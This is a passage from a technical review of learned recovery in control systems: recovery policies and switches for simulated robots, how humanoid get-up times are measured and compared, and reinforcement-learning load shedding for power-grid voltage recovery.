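Another option is to correct the task policy's action without replacing it. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, train a network on positive and negative examples of actions. After a positive example, such as braking in time to stop before a wall, the agent can still recover. After a negative one, such as accelerating past the last point at which it could stop, failure is inevitable. For each state, the network outputs numbers G and h that limit the action x to values satisfying Gx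 ≤ h. Training penalises limits that exclude a positive example or allow a negative one. The agent then carries out the permitted action closest to the one its policy proposed.

Classified examples are rarely available in advance, so a specialised reinforcement learning process collects doubtful cases and classifies them while the main policy trains. On simulated collision-avoidance tasks, Pham and colleagues obtained higher rewards in fewer training iterations. With such limits on its movement, a robot moving diagonally towards a wall can slide along it instead of backing away. But a robot heading straight for the wall would stop, so the task policy still has to learn a way round.

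### Screening a recovery policy before using it

A switch is only useful if the recovery policy can handle the states in which it takes over. *SafeExplorer* examined this directly with recovery policies trained for several simulated robots. Its switch measures how far the robot's height and tilt are from the normal upright pose. If this distance exceeds a set limit, the recovery policy takes control until the robot is back within the limit. The limit grows during training, which gives the task policy more freedom as it improves.

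Each recovery policy trained on randomised failures, which started with the joints anywhere in most or all of their range, the body at a random height and tilt, and almost no movement. Training left out the rewards for travelling, so the remaining reward favoured surviving near the normal pose. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and on the four-legged Go1, the recovery policy prevented a fall in 97 to 100 per cent of handovers. On Ant, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, depending on how the task policy had been trained. These figures come from one training run per case.

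*SafeExplorer* attributes Ant's weakness to a penalty on control effort, equal to half the sum of the squared motor commands. At full power, Ant's eight motors would incur a penalty of 4 points per step, while staying healthy earned only 1. The reward therefore did little to encourage the forceful movements Ant needs to regain its balance. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the designers did not train a version with a smaller penalty. Interventions on Ant lasted 159 steps on average, or about 8 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second on HalfCheetah.

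The task policy trains with PPO, but its policy update leaves out the steps on which the recovery policy acted. A separate term trains it to imitate the recovery policy's actions from successful recoveries only. With this method, Ant fell 866 times in training, compared with 37,600 times under ordinary PPO. Training the recovery policy involved another 17,723 falls, so for a single run the total was only about halved.

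*SafeExplorer* also tried storing the proposed actions, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do, and Ant fell about 52,000 times. The original Recovery RL algorithm can learn correctly from such records, but PPO assumes that the policy being trained chose the recorded behaviour. The comparison used the simpler height-and-tilt switch, so it tests only the storage method, not Recovery RL as a whole.

A fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, shows how much harm a weak recovery policy can do. The designers let a walker run without help and saved 200 states in which it had just crossed the switching boundary. If nothing intervened, 88 to 97 per cent of these states led to a fall within about 20 steps. The catch rate is the share of them from which a recovery policy brings the robot back to safety. The designers then used three recovery policies with the same switch:

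| Recovery policy | Catch rate | Falls in task training | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37,954 | 848 |
| Strongest | 97 per cent | 9,634 | 636 |
| Second | 72 per cent | 120,080 | 29 |
| Weakest | 58 per cent | 115,608 | 30 |

The strongest recovery policy cut falls to about a quarter but also lowered the task reward. The other two tripled falls and left the robot unable to learn its task, although they could recover from most of the test states. *SafeExplorer* reports that the catch rate predicted these outcomes, while the return from the recovery policies' own training did not. The return probably failed as a predictor because that training started from nearly motionless poses sampled by the designers, whereas a robot at handover is already falling. Three policies on one simulated robot are too few to set a pass mark, but the test takes little compute because it requires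 no task training.

A good recovery policy also achieves little if the switch does not detect the accident. The first switch for Walker2D combined height in metres and tilt in radians into one distance. A walker that sank straight down never reached a distance above about 0.55, so once the permitted distance had grown past that, the switch did not detect the collapse. In 61 per cent of the falls with this switch, the recovery policy had not acted at all during the episode. Even with the strongest recovery policy, at least 33,000 falls remained. The designers fixed the problem by dividing height and tilt by the amounts that count as a fall, so that either kind of fall reaches a distance of about 1.

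### Adding recovery to an unprepared policy

The task policy also has to cope with the state the system is in when it regains control. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) tested this with a car in the CARLA simulator. A handwritten recovery module takes over if the car hits something, leaves the road or stays below 0.5 kilometres per hour for more than 50 steps. If the car has stalled, the module tries short moves forwards and backwards with different steering. The driving policy resumes when the car exceeds 5 kilometres per hour or after 30 steps.

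The experiment compared four conditions in three road layouts, with 20 episodes for each combination. The table gives the mean reward:

| Driving policy | Recovery module | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 92.4 | 56.6 | −48.0 |
| Original | Tries moves in a fixed order | −44.3 | −3.9 | −66.7 |
| Retrained | Tries moves in a fixed order | 50.7 | 98.6 | −4.3 |
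| Retrained | Picks the move with the lowest predicted collision risk | 34.1 | 69.9 | 31.7 |

Adding the module to the original policy lowered the mean reward in all three layouts, but only the drop on the straight road, 137 points, was statistically significant. The paper's text gives this drop as 45 per cent, but that figure comes from comparing the original policy without recovery to the retrained policy with the fixed-order module. Fatima and colleagues explain that the module moved the car out of trouble and the policy then repeated the actions that had got it stuck. This is the conflict that Wang and colleagues describe, but on a longer cycle, and it occurred even though the module started and ended recovery at different speeds.

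The retrained policy trained for up to 2,000 more episodes with the module active. It also received extra reward during recovery for actions that a causal model, built from driving records, rated as unlikely to end in failure. With the fixed-order module, it earned significantly more reward than the original policy on the straight road and at the T-junction. Fatima and colleagues credit the causal model, but they did not retrain a policy with the module and without the causal model, so practice at taking over from the module may explain much of the gain.

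The complete system still earned less reward on the straight road than the original policy with no recovery. Compared with that policy, the retrained one with the fixed-order module had 155 to 607 per cent more collisions, depending on the layout. Its recoveries brought the car above 5 kilometres per hour in 63 per cent of attempts on the straight road, 17 per cent at the T-junction and 6 per cent at the roundabout. All the episodes used one map with fixed weather. The paper also made 60 statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, so the weaker results could be due to chance.

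### The case for and against a single policy

A single policy avoids all of these switching errors because there is no alarm to miss and no handover to a network that is unprepared for the current state. It can also resume the task without a pause. Sigmaban, the small humanoid described earlier, has to hold its standing pose for half a second before its walking controller may start, whereas a robot with a single policy can take its first step while it is still rising. If the single policy's reward also covers the task, it favors recoveries that end in a pose from which the robot can continue. The reward for a separate recovery policy does this only if the designer builds it in. ReLoco and KungfuAthleteBot, two systems for legged robots, use a single policy, as does the dancing humanoid that Yang and colleagues trained.

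The main argument against a single policy is that recovery and normal operation compete for training episodes and need different effort penalties. Lee and colleagues reported, without giving measurements, that policies trained on several tasks slipped often and adopted overcautious postures, and that designing a suitable reward took much more work. Separate policies can also run at different speeds. For example, ANYmal's self-righting policy issues 20 commands per second, while its walking policy issues 200.

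Separate policies are easier to repair, because a designer can retrain one without disturbing the other. A finished recovery policy can also serve many training runs. On Ant, training the recovery policy took 17,723 falls. If 40 runs share that total, the reduction in falls compared with ordinary PPO is 29-fold instead of twofold.

These experiments do not show which design recovers faster, because none trained both designs on the same accidents for the same time. *SafeExplorer* trained ordinary PPO as a single policy but ended each episode at a fall, so the policy was never trained on getting up.

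A designer can also start with two policies and teach the task policy some of the recovery policy's skill. Wang and colleagues do this with an extra reward, and *SafeExplorer* uses an imitation term. When the recovery policy was switched off after training, Ant still earned a reward of 3,124, compared with 1,215 for the next best version of the method. Go1 lost about 11 per cent of its reward without it, and Walker2D lost more than half. Designers can therefore check whether a particular machine still needs the recovery policy by switching that policy off in simulation.

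## Measured recovery times in legged robots

A recovery time depends on how the experimenters define the normal state, as the tests on the dancing humanoid showed. Teams also differ in when they start timing, how long the robot must stay upright and how they treat failed attempts.

### Starting and stopping the clock

In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) kicked over a standing humanoid and timed the fall and the recovery separately. The robot took 0.96 seconds on average to come to rest on the ground and another 2.64 seconds to get up. Starting the clock at the kick therefore gives a total of 3.6 seconds. Most simulated tests start with the robot at rest on the ground, so they leave out the fall, when a good controller could already be preparing to get up.

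Recovery time runs until the robot meets a definition of upright. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) requires the robot's head to be at least 1.1 metres high when the episode ends. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) requires the central part of the robot's body to rise above 0.7 metres and stay there for the rest of the episode. In some of its tests, *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* requires the centre of mass to stay above 0.85 metres for at least a second with almost no vertical movement. These rules exclude a robot that jumps to the right height and falls down again.

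Average recovery times usually include only successful attempts, which favours a controller that recovers quickly from easy falls and fails on hard ones. For example, Fu and colleagues tested a controller that copies a single recorded get-up movement. It always succeeded from poses in the recording, taking 3.84 seconds. From 1,000 random fallen poses, it succeeded in only 49.7 per cent of attempts, but its average time was shorter, at 2.93 seconds.

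One remedy is to count each failure as the full time allowed, which was 5 seconds in this test. The copying controller's average from random poses then becomes 0.497 × 2.93 + 0.503 × 5 = 3.97 seconds. ReLoco, the controller that Fu and colleagues designed, succeeded in 98.3 per cent of the same attempts, so its average rises only from 2.02 to 2.07 seconds.

### From ANYmal to the first humanoids

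Older commercial robots got up by replaying joint movements that engineers had tuned by hand. These movements were slow because they didn't use momentum. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used simulation to train a policy that rolls the four-legged ANYmal over by swinging its legs. They placed the real robot in nine random poses, including one almost upside down and others with the body resting on its own legs. It righted itself every time, taking less than three seconds in the example they illustrate.

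The policy worked on its first attempt on the real robot, and the team raised its success rate to 100 per cent by relaxing the limits on joint speed. The work took about a week, compared with about two days for a walking policy. Getting the robot to stand up in simulation was easy. Most of the extra effort went into discouraging hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts, which were difficult to express as penalties.

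The five seconds that Lee and colleagues reported for their three-policy ANYmal controller is an upper limit, not an average, and covers only the time until the body is upright. At that point the robot is sitting and still has to stand up and walk.

A humanoid has to lift its body higher and balance it on two feet. Robots fell in 26 of the 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition, and 25 of the falls required human help, according to He and colleagues. Their system, HumanUP, trains the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall, in two stages. The first policy trains with a simplified body model, a standard lying pose and only weak penalties for rough movement. It learns to stand up in less than a second, which is too violent for a real robot. The researchers slow this movement to eight seconds and train a second policy to imitate it from 10,000 different poses,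 on varied ground and with strong penalties.

The real G1 stood up in about 6 seconds, compared with nearly 11 using the manufacturer's hand-designed controller. On six surfaces ranging from concrete to snow, it got up from its back in 78.3 per cent of trials, compared with 41.7 per cent using the manufacturer's. A robot lying face down first needs another policy to roll it onto its back, which adds to the total time.

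Huang and colleagues trained the G1 in a single stage with a system called HoST. Early in training, the simulator pulls the robot upwards with a force of 200 newtons, more than half its weight, once its trunk is nearly vertical. Each time the robot ends an episode with its head high enough, the program reduces the force by 20 newtons and slightly tightens a limit on the size of motor commands. The robot can therefore move violently early in training, but has to move more gently as it learns to stand. In simulation, HoST succeeded in 99.5 per cent of trials on flat ground. The real robot stood up in all 20 trials, which covered the ground, a platform, a wall and a slope. When trained without a term that keeps similar observations from producing very different commands, it shook and succeeded in only 11 of 20.

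### KungfuAthleteBot

The shortest humanoid recovery time in these studies is 0.69 seconds, which Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured in *KungfuAthleteBot*. Their G1 policy mainly copies martial-arts movements from videos, but it must also get up after a fall and rejoin the movement.

To simulate falls, the program switches off the robot's simulated motors and lets it collapse on floors with random friction. The program saves the resulting poses, then starts some training episodes from them and others from a frame of the martial-arts movement. During recovery, the robot can stray from the recorded movement for up to 150 steps in a row, or three seconds, before the program ends the episode.

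Whenever the robot's shoulders are too far from their height in the recording, the robot receives extra penalties for the height difference, for facing or leaning the wrong way, and for moving across the floor before it stands.

Lei and colleagues compared the policy with published systems from the same fallen poses, with the robot face down, face up, on its side or with its limbs twisted. The robot counted as recovered once its shoulders had stayed near standing height and its body close to the right orientation for half a second. KungfuAthleteBot took 0.69 seconds on average, HoST 2.06 and HumanUP 6.71. Three other systems took between 1.57 and 2.47 seconds. The results come from three repeated trials.

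The 0.69 seconds presumably ends when the robot first reaches the pose and excludes the half-second hold, since including it would leave less than 0.2 seconds to stand up. HumanUP takes longer partly because He and colleagues deliberately slowed its movement. Lei and colleagues warn that time alone can favour policies that trade stability for speed. They count failures separately, but their comparison table lists no success rates, so readers can't tell whether the fastest policy was also the most reliable.

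The paper describes recovery time as "an outcome rather than a target" because no part of the reward measures time directly. But the recovery penalties apply at every step until the robot's shoulders are high enough, so a robot that stands up sooner accumulates a smaller penalty. These penalties work much like the delay penalty described earlier, even if they were not meant to speed up recovery.

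Lei and colleagues tested the parts of the system on a five-minute tai chi sequence, with training episodes of up to 500 steps:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Movement copying only | Full 500 steps after about 2,500 training iterations |
| Complete system | Full 500 steps with similar accuracy, after about 16,000 iterations |
| Fallen starts only, no tolerance | Episodes end after one step |
| Fallen starts only, three seconds of tolerance | Episodes end after about 150 steps |
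| No penalty for shoulder height | 300 to 400 steps, but no recovery from falls |
| No penalty for body orientation | Training collapses after about 5,000 iterations |

When training used only fallen starts and a three-second tolerance, episodes lasted almost exactly three seconds because the robot stayed down until its time ran out. It learned to get up only when training also included normal starts, which let it practise the movement it had to return to. Learning both skills took more than six times as many iterations as learning the movement alone, but the extra iterations run in the simulator, not on the finished robot.

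### ReLoco

ReLoco also uses a single policy, but its ordinary task is walking and running at a commanded speed. The robot, Tiangong 3.0, is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 64.5 kilograms. Half of the training episodes start from a frame of a get-up movement, anywhere from fallen to nearly upright, and the rest start from any frame in a library of walking and get-up movements. Every 15 to 20 seconds, the simulator also changes the robot's velocity by up to 5 metres per second forwards or backwards and up to 3 metres per second sideways, which can knock it over mid-stride.

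To make early training easier, the simulator pulls the robot's head upwards while it is down, with a force of 400 newtons, about 63 per cent of the robot's weight. Once the robot gets up in more than 80 per cent of recent attempts, the force drops by 20 newtons each time it starts from a fall, until it reaches zero.

Recorded human movements also help the policy learn. Fu and colleagues first have a simulated robot imitate them, which removes most of the frames in which a limb passes through the floor or a joint bends too far. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to distinguish the policy's movements from these examples. The policy earns more reward when its movements resemble the examples, and this makes up half of its reward during recovery. The discriminator scores upright and fallen movement separately, so that it does not compare a fallen robot's movements with walking.

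In simulation, the policy got up from 96.8 per cent of random fallen poses. In a harder test, a force of 1,600 to 2,000 newtons applied for 0.3 seconds knocked the robot over while it was moving. The robot had to stand up and then, after five seconds to settle, follow its commanded speed for another five seconds with an average error of at most 0.3 metres per second. It succeeded in 97 per cent of trials. This definition of recovery is stricter than standing upright because it requires the robot to resume its task.

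Fu and colleagues then kicked the real robot 47 times while it stood still. It stayed on its feet five times and fell and recovered 34 times. The other eight kicks triggered the hardware's protection system, which ended the trial. The policy therefore recovered from every fall in which it remained in control. Counting the eight protection stops as failures would lower the success rate to 34 out of 42, or 81 per cent, which is the more relevant figure for an owner who wants the robot to get up without help.

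The mean get-up time of 2.64 seconds covers the first ten recoveries from each position. The robot took 2.07 seconds from its back, 2.81 from its side and 3.04 from its front, so the average depends on the mix of falls. Fu and colleagues also kicked it 21 times while it was walking or running. It kept its balance 16 times, fell and resumed moving four times, and triggered the protection system once. The researchers did not measure the force of the kicks, so these tests do not show how hard a kick the robot can withstand.

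### When practice on falls was not enough

Fu and colleagues also trained a version of ReLoco without the motion examples. It followed walking commands more accurately than the full system, with an average speed error of 0.07 metres per second against 0.13. But although its training had included staged falls, it never got up in 1,250 trials that began from settled fallen poses. When a push knocked it over in motion, it got up and resumed its task in about 8 per cent of trials, against 97 per cent for the full system.

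Motion examples are not the only solution, since HoST learns to stand without any. But other systems failed in much the same way when their designers removed a different kind of help:

| System | What the designers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoco, by Fu and colleagues | Motion examples | No recoveries from settled fallen poses |
| HoST, by Huang and colleagues | Lifting force | Success only when starting on a raised platform |
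| HoST, by Huang and colleagues | Separate critics for four groups of rewards | No successes |
| HumanUP, by He and colleagues | Separation into two stages | Did not learn to get up |

The cause in each case is probably that an untrained policy almost never stands up by chance, as described earlier. The tests of the lifting force fit this explanation. HoST needs the force to learn to stand from the ground. ReLoco, which has motion examples, learned without it but took about 16,900 iterations to pass a success rate of 80 per cent. With a force of 400 newtons, it had passed that rate and no longer needed any lifting after about 1,900 iterations. A force of 600 newtons took longer to withdraw. The final success rates were 91.5 per cent without the force, 95.5 per cent with 400 newtons and 92 per cent with 600 newtons. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small differences between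 the final rates may be due to chance.

The balance-based controller from March 2026 relies on a different kind of help. During training, its critic receives measurements of balance that the real robot can't easily obtain, including the capture point. This is the spot on the ground where the robot would have to step to stop itself from falling:

ξ = p + v / √(g/h)

Here p is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its horizontal velocity, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. When the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and moves forwards at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is about 15 centimetres ahead of it. If the capture point is outside the area under and between the feet, the robot has to take a step or find another support. The policy receives more reward when the capture point is inside or close to this area.

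The designers also use a curriculum in which the simulated motors can at first produce ten times their real torque, and this limit gradually falls to the real value. When the robot stands up, the simulator knocks it over again, so it practises the whole cycle of falling and getting up.

This policy recovered in 93.4 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials and took 5 seconds on average. The starting poses included squatting, kneeling and sitting as well as lying face up, so some were easier to recover from than a real fall. The policy succeeded in all ten trials on a real Unitree H1-2, but in three of them the joints began to shake after recovery and the operators intervened as a precaution.

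For the ablation, the designers simultaneously removed the critic's balance measurements, the capture-point rewards and the curriculum. With the reduced policy, the robot never got up, and every episode ended because it had gone two seconds without raising its centre of mass, compared with 6.7 per cent of episodes with the full policy. The designers conclude that information about balance was essential, but the test doesn't rule out other explanations. The missing curriculum could have caused the failure by itself, since motors with ten times the normal torque make it much easier to find a way to stand.

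### The price of a fast recovery

A faster rise needs more force. Suppose the robot's centre of mass rises by h in time t, speeding up evenly for the first half and slowing evenly for the second. The acceleration is then 4h/t². For a rise of 0.6 metres, this is 0.6 metres per second squared if the robot takes 2 seconds and 5 if it takes 0.69 seconds. During the first half of the rise, the robot pushes on the ground with about 1.06 times its weight in the slower case and about 1.5 times in the faster one. Real recoveries also involve rolling over and moving the legs into place, which leaves less time for the rise and increases the forces further.

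Fu and colleagues measured these costs by running HoST, ReLoco and the copying controller on the same simulated Tiangong 3.0, from the same 1,000 random fallen poses. The motors could produce up to 400 newton-metres. All columns except the success rate are averages over successful attempts:

| Controller | Success rate | Recovery time | Mechanical work | Peak torque | Joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
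| HoST | 99.9 per cent | 1.57 s | 10.7 kJ | 400 N·m | 131 rad/s² |
| ReLoco | 98.3 per cent | 2.02 s | 3.1 kJ | 307 N·m | 42 rad/s² |
| Copying controller | 49.7 per cent | 2.93 s | 1.8 kJ | 343 N·m | 20 rad/s² |

HoST recovered 0.45 seconds faster than ReLoco, but its motors did about three and a half times as much work. Lifting a 64.5-kilogram robot's centre of mass by 0.8 metres takes only about 0.5 kilojoules, so most of the work in both cases went into speeding up and slowing down the limbs and body. HoST also reached the torque limit, and a motor at its limit cannot supply more torque if a foot slips or the robot is carrying a load.

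For a robot that seldom falls, using 10 kilojoules to recover matters less than repeated peak torques and hard contacts. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive recovery increases motor wear, mechanical stress and the danger to people nearby. They think a robot should be usable again within the time its task allows, and that recovering faster than that has little value. A boxing robot loses points while it is on the floor, but two more seconds may make no difference to a warehouse robot. Their comparison does not include forces, torques or energy for the 0.69-second recovery.

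When Huang and colleagues compared faster and slower recoveries with HoST, the slower ones were smoother but used more energy, especially when the robot was leaning against a wall. In the comparison between HoST and ReLoco, the slower recovery used less energy. These results are compatible because energy use depends on how the robot moves as well as how long it takes. A robot that makes the same awkward movement for longer may use more energy, while a different movement can be both slower and more efficient.

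Mechanical work also leaves out some of the strain on the motors. A motor holding a bent arm still under load does no mechanical work, but it draws current and heats up. He and colleagues recorded motor temperatures and found that the manufacturer's 11-second movement heated the arm motors much more than HumanUP's 6-second one. The manufacturer's controller pushes the robot up with its arms, whose motors can produce 25 newton-metres of torque, while HumanUP relies more on the legs, whose motors can produce 83 newton-metres.

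A controller with a high success rate in simulation can still be unsafe to run on a real robot. He et al. tested an earlier method, designed for animated characters, on a simulated G1. The robot got up from face-down poses in 99 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent using HumanUP. But it used more than 14 times as much power as with HumanUP and kept jumping after it had stood up, so they judged the method unsafe for the real robot.

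Designers may not have to fix the recovery speed during training. *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (Azulay, Hsieh and Yu, 2026) describes RISE, a system that predicts the robot's next second of movement and adjusts the prediction towards a requested rise time. An operator could use the same trained network for a quick recovery in a competition and a gentle one near people. The paper also reports peak contact force, peak torque and the share of time that joints spend at 99 per cent or more of their torque limit, and measurements like these make a recovery time much more informative.

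### Why times from different papers cannot be ranked

The main results come from different robots and different tests:

| Source | Robot | Recovery time | When the clock stops | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ANYmal, real | At most 5 s | Body upright, robot still sitting | 50 of 50 poses |
| He and colleagues | G1, real | About 6 s | Robot standing | 78.3 per cent on six surfaces |
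| Lei and colleagues | G1 | 0.69 s | Shoulders and body near the standing pose, held for 0.5 s | Not listed with the times |
| Fu and colleagues | Tiangong 3.0, simulated | 2.02 s | Torso above 1 m and within 37 degrees of vertical, held for 0.5 s | 98.3 per cent |
| Fu and colleagues | Tiangong 3.0, real | 2.64 s | Robot stably upright | 34 of 42, counting protection stops as failures |
| *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* | H1-2, simulated | 5 s | Robot upright | 93.4 per cent |

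The same method can have quite different recovery times in different tests. HoST took 2.06 seconds on the G1 in the comparison by Lei and colleagues, but 1.57 seconds on Tiangong 3.0 in the one by Fu and colleagues. Tiangong 3.0 is 29 per cent taller, so by the formula for a simple rise it should need about 13 per cent more time at the same acceleration. Differences in motor strength, starting poses, training and the definition of upright must have outweighed the difference in height.

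*ROOF* found that HoST and HumanUP, which had trained without overhead obstacles, succeeded in nearly all trials in the open but less often under a low plate.

Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable because every controller starts from the same poses and is judged by the same definition of recovery. However, the team running the test has usually spent more effort on its own controller than on adapting its competitors'. KungfuAthleteBot was about three times as fast as HoST on one robot, and ReLoco was somewhat slower than HoST on another, but these results can't be combined to compare KungfuAthleteBot with ReLoco because neither team tested the other's controller. The gap between 0.69 and 2.02 seconds could come from the robots and the tests as much as from the training.

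## Measured recovery in power grids and cloud services

It is easier to decide when a power grid or cloud service has recovered than when a walking robot has, because each robotics team chooses its own definition of upright. Power engineers have a standard for how quickly voltage must return after a fault, and companies that run web services set targets for response times. Finding a fair comparison for learned controllers is harder, and several of the largest gains reported for them were measured against weak baselines.

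### Why voltage stays low after a short circuit

A short circuit pulls down the voltage across part of a grid. Protective switches usually clear the fault within a fraction of a second, and the voltage should then return at once. On a hot day, air conditioners may keep it low for several seconds.

*Development of Reduced Feeder and Load Models* (2025) describes how home air conditioners can delay voltage recovery after a fault. Their motors have so little inertia that they can stop turning during the fault. Stalled motors stay connected and draw a very large amount of reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields but does no mechanical work. The extra current lowers the voltage on the lines they share with other equipment, which keeps the motors from restarting. Engineers call this fault-induced delayed voltage recovery.

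Load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers, breaks this loop. Less current flows, so less voltage is lost along the lines and the voltage rises for everyone still connected. Most utilities use relays at substations to shed load automatically. If the voltage stays below a threshold for a set time, the relay disconnects a block of load and repeats this if the voltage is still too low. Relays react quickly, but they do not coordinate and may disconnect more customers than necessary.

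The standard that researchers use for this problem sets a minimum voltage that rises over time:

| Time since the fault cleared | Minimum voltage, as a share of nominal |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 seconds | 0.7 |
| 0.33 to 0.5 seconds | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 0.9 |
| After 1.5 seconds | 0.95 |

### Charging for low voltage and for lost load

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, turn these deadlines into a reward. At each step the controller receives

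r = c₁ × Σ min(Vᵢ − Vₘᵢₙ, 0) − c₂ × Σ ΔPⱼ − c₃ × u

Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i, a point in the grid where lines and customers connect, and Vₘᵢₙ is the minimum voltage at that moment. ΔPⱼ is the load the controller has just disconnected at bus j, and u penalises attempts to shed load where none is left. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each part counts toward the reward. If any monitored voltage is still below 0.95 more than four seconds after the fault clears, the reward for that step is −1,000 instead.

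Suppose the voltage at one bus sticks at 0.85. The controller receives no penalty during the first half second, because 0.85 is above the minimum. For the next second the shortfall is 0.05, and after that it is 0.10. Every step of low voltage adds to the penalty, whereas each block of shed load is penalized only once. The controller therefore does better by shedding early if it has to shed at all. It receives no reward for keeping the voltage above the minimum.

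The 1,000-point penalty starts long after the last deadline, so a controller that misses the 1.5-second deadline receives only the ordinary penalty for the shortfall. This may explain why the first policy that Vu and colleagues trained missed some deadlines on a simulated 39-bus grid. After a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, one of the training cases, three of the four monitored buses failed to reach 0.9 within half a second, and two of them also failed to reach 0.95 within 1.5 seconds.

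The team then added a term λf to the reward, where f is negative whenever a voltage is below the minimum or above 1.5 times nominal. Training doubles λ after any iteration in which a voltage breaks these limits and halves it otherwise, so the penalty for missing a deadline keeps rising until the policy meets it. With this term, all four buses recovered on time after the same fault. The new policy also did better than the old one after a fault at bus 7, where neither had been trained. Vu and colleagues show results for only these two faults, too few to estimate a success rate.

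### Learned shedding against relays

Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) report a larger comparison in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward has no weights to tune. While voltages are too low, it is the sum of the shortfalls, which is always negative. Once voltages meet the standard, it is the percentage of load still connected, which is never negative. Restoring the voltage therefore always scores at least as well as leaving it low, and the controller then scores higher by keeping more load connected.

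They also stored records of a relay's decisions and mixed them with the policy's own experience during training. Random shedding can make the simulated voltage collapse, and the relay's cautious actions gave the policy safer examples to learn from. They then ran 2,000 tests on each of two simulated grids:

| Grid | Controller | Tests that met the standard | Average load still connected |
|---|---|---|---|
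| 12-bus | Learned | 98.40 per cent | 88.54 per cent |
| 12-bus | Relay | 0.75 per cent | 81.22 per cent |
| 68-bus | Learned | 89.15 per cent | 93.82 per cent |
| 68-bus | Relay | 0 per cent | 85.55 per cent |

In these simulations, the learned controller usually met the standard's deadlines, far more often than the relay did, and it disconnected fewer customers. But the relay was a very weak baseline, meeting the standard in only 15 of the 2,000 tests on the smaller grid and in none on the larger one. Zhang, Yue and Wang explain that the relay acts too late because it cannot predict how the voltage will change. They did not test a relay set to act sooner, which might have closed part of the gap, so the results do not show how much of the learned controller's advantage a better rule could have matched.

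Training on many faults is slow because a detailed grid simulator solves a large set of equations at every step. Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict the simulator's output, then trained the policy mainly on those predictions. On a 300-bus grid, this cut training time from about 6,500 seconds to 800 and the number of simulator samples needed from 600,000 to 15,000.

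The predictions are slightly wrong, and near the 0.95 threshold a tiny error can make a successful recovery look like a failure and trigger the full penalty. Hossain and colleagues therefore made the penalty rise gradually as the predicted voltage falls below 0.95. In their tests, the resulting policy earned an average reward of −3,860, compared with −3,829 for a policy trained on the simulator itself. The difference is less than 1 per cent, but the reward combines low voltage and lost load, so it does not show which policy restored the voltage sooner.

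The three teams staged different ranges of faults:

| Grid | Faults in training | Faults in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 3 locations, lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds | 1 familiar and 1 new location, lasting 0.15 seconds |
| 12-bus and 68-bus | Various locations, lasting 0.05 to 0.07 seconds, with load at 90 to 120 per cent of normal | 2,000 random cases per grid from the same ranges |
| 300-bus | 6 locations, lasting 0.1 seconds, with 4 patterns of generation and load | The same 6 locations and 27 new ones, lasting 0.1 seconds, with the same 4 patterns |

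None of these tests used a fault longer than those in training, although a longer fault gives more motors time to stall.

### Grid studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies give the controller more information or more to control. *Graph-Based Topological Embedding and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Voltage Control* (2025) gives the policy recent voltages and a map of how the buses connect. The map matters because a fault can take a line out of service, which changes the best place to shed load. The paper reports less load shedding and better voltage recovery on the 39-bus grid.

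*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) addresses a different failure, a sudden shortage of generation that slows a grid's generators and drops the frequency below the normal 60 hertz. The policy can raise the output of other generators and shed load in stages. In simulation, it kept the frequency above 59.58 hertz and brought it back to 59.91 hertz within 40 seconds. It also worked with communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds. A delay that long would be much more serious for voltage control, because the 0.8 and 0.9 voltage thresholds both take effect before it ends.

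A failure can also spread as overloaded lines switch off and push their load onto others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained policies to set generator output during such a cascade, then compared them with two very simple rules over 1,000 episodes on each grid:

| Controller | Win rate, 14-bus grid | Win rate, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
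| Learned policy | 95.5 per cent | 97.8 per cent |
| All generators at full output | 93.3 per cent | 8.4 per cent |
| All generators at half output | 85.6 per cent | 97.0 per cent |

On the larger grid, the learned policy beat a fixed setting of half power by 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Its advantage is that it did well on both grids, whereas which of the two fixed rules worked better depended on the grid. An engineer could still find the better fixed rule for a particular grid by testing both rules.

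Recovery after a storm takes much longer because repair crews have to travel. *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) tested a learned dispatcher in simulations on a 13-bus network, where it restored critical loads in a median of 85 minutes. Two simple dispatch rules took 125 and 135 minutes, while a conventional optimisation program that recalculated its plan as conditions changed took 90. The learned dispatcher needed 6 milliseconds per decision and the program about 12 seconds. That speed would be decisive for voltage control, but it matters much less when recovery takes over an hour. Comparing the dispatcher only with the simple rules would have made the benefit of learning look about eight to ten times as large.

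### FIRM: causing shortages in a running cluster

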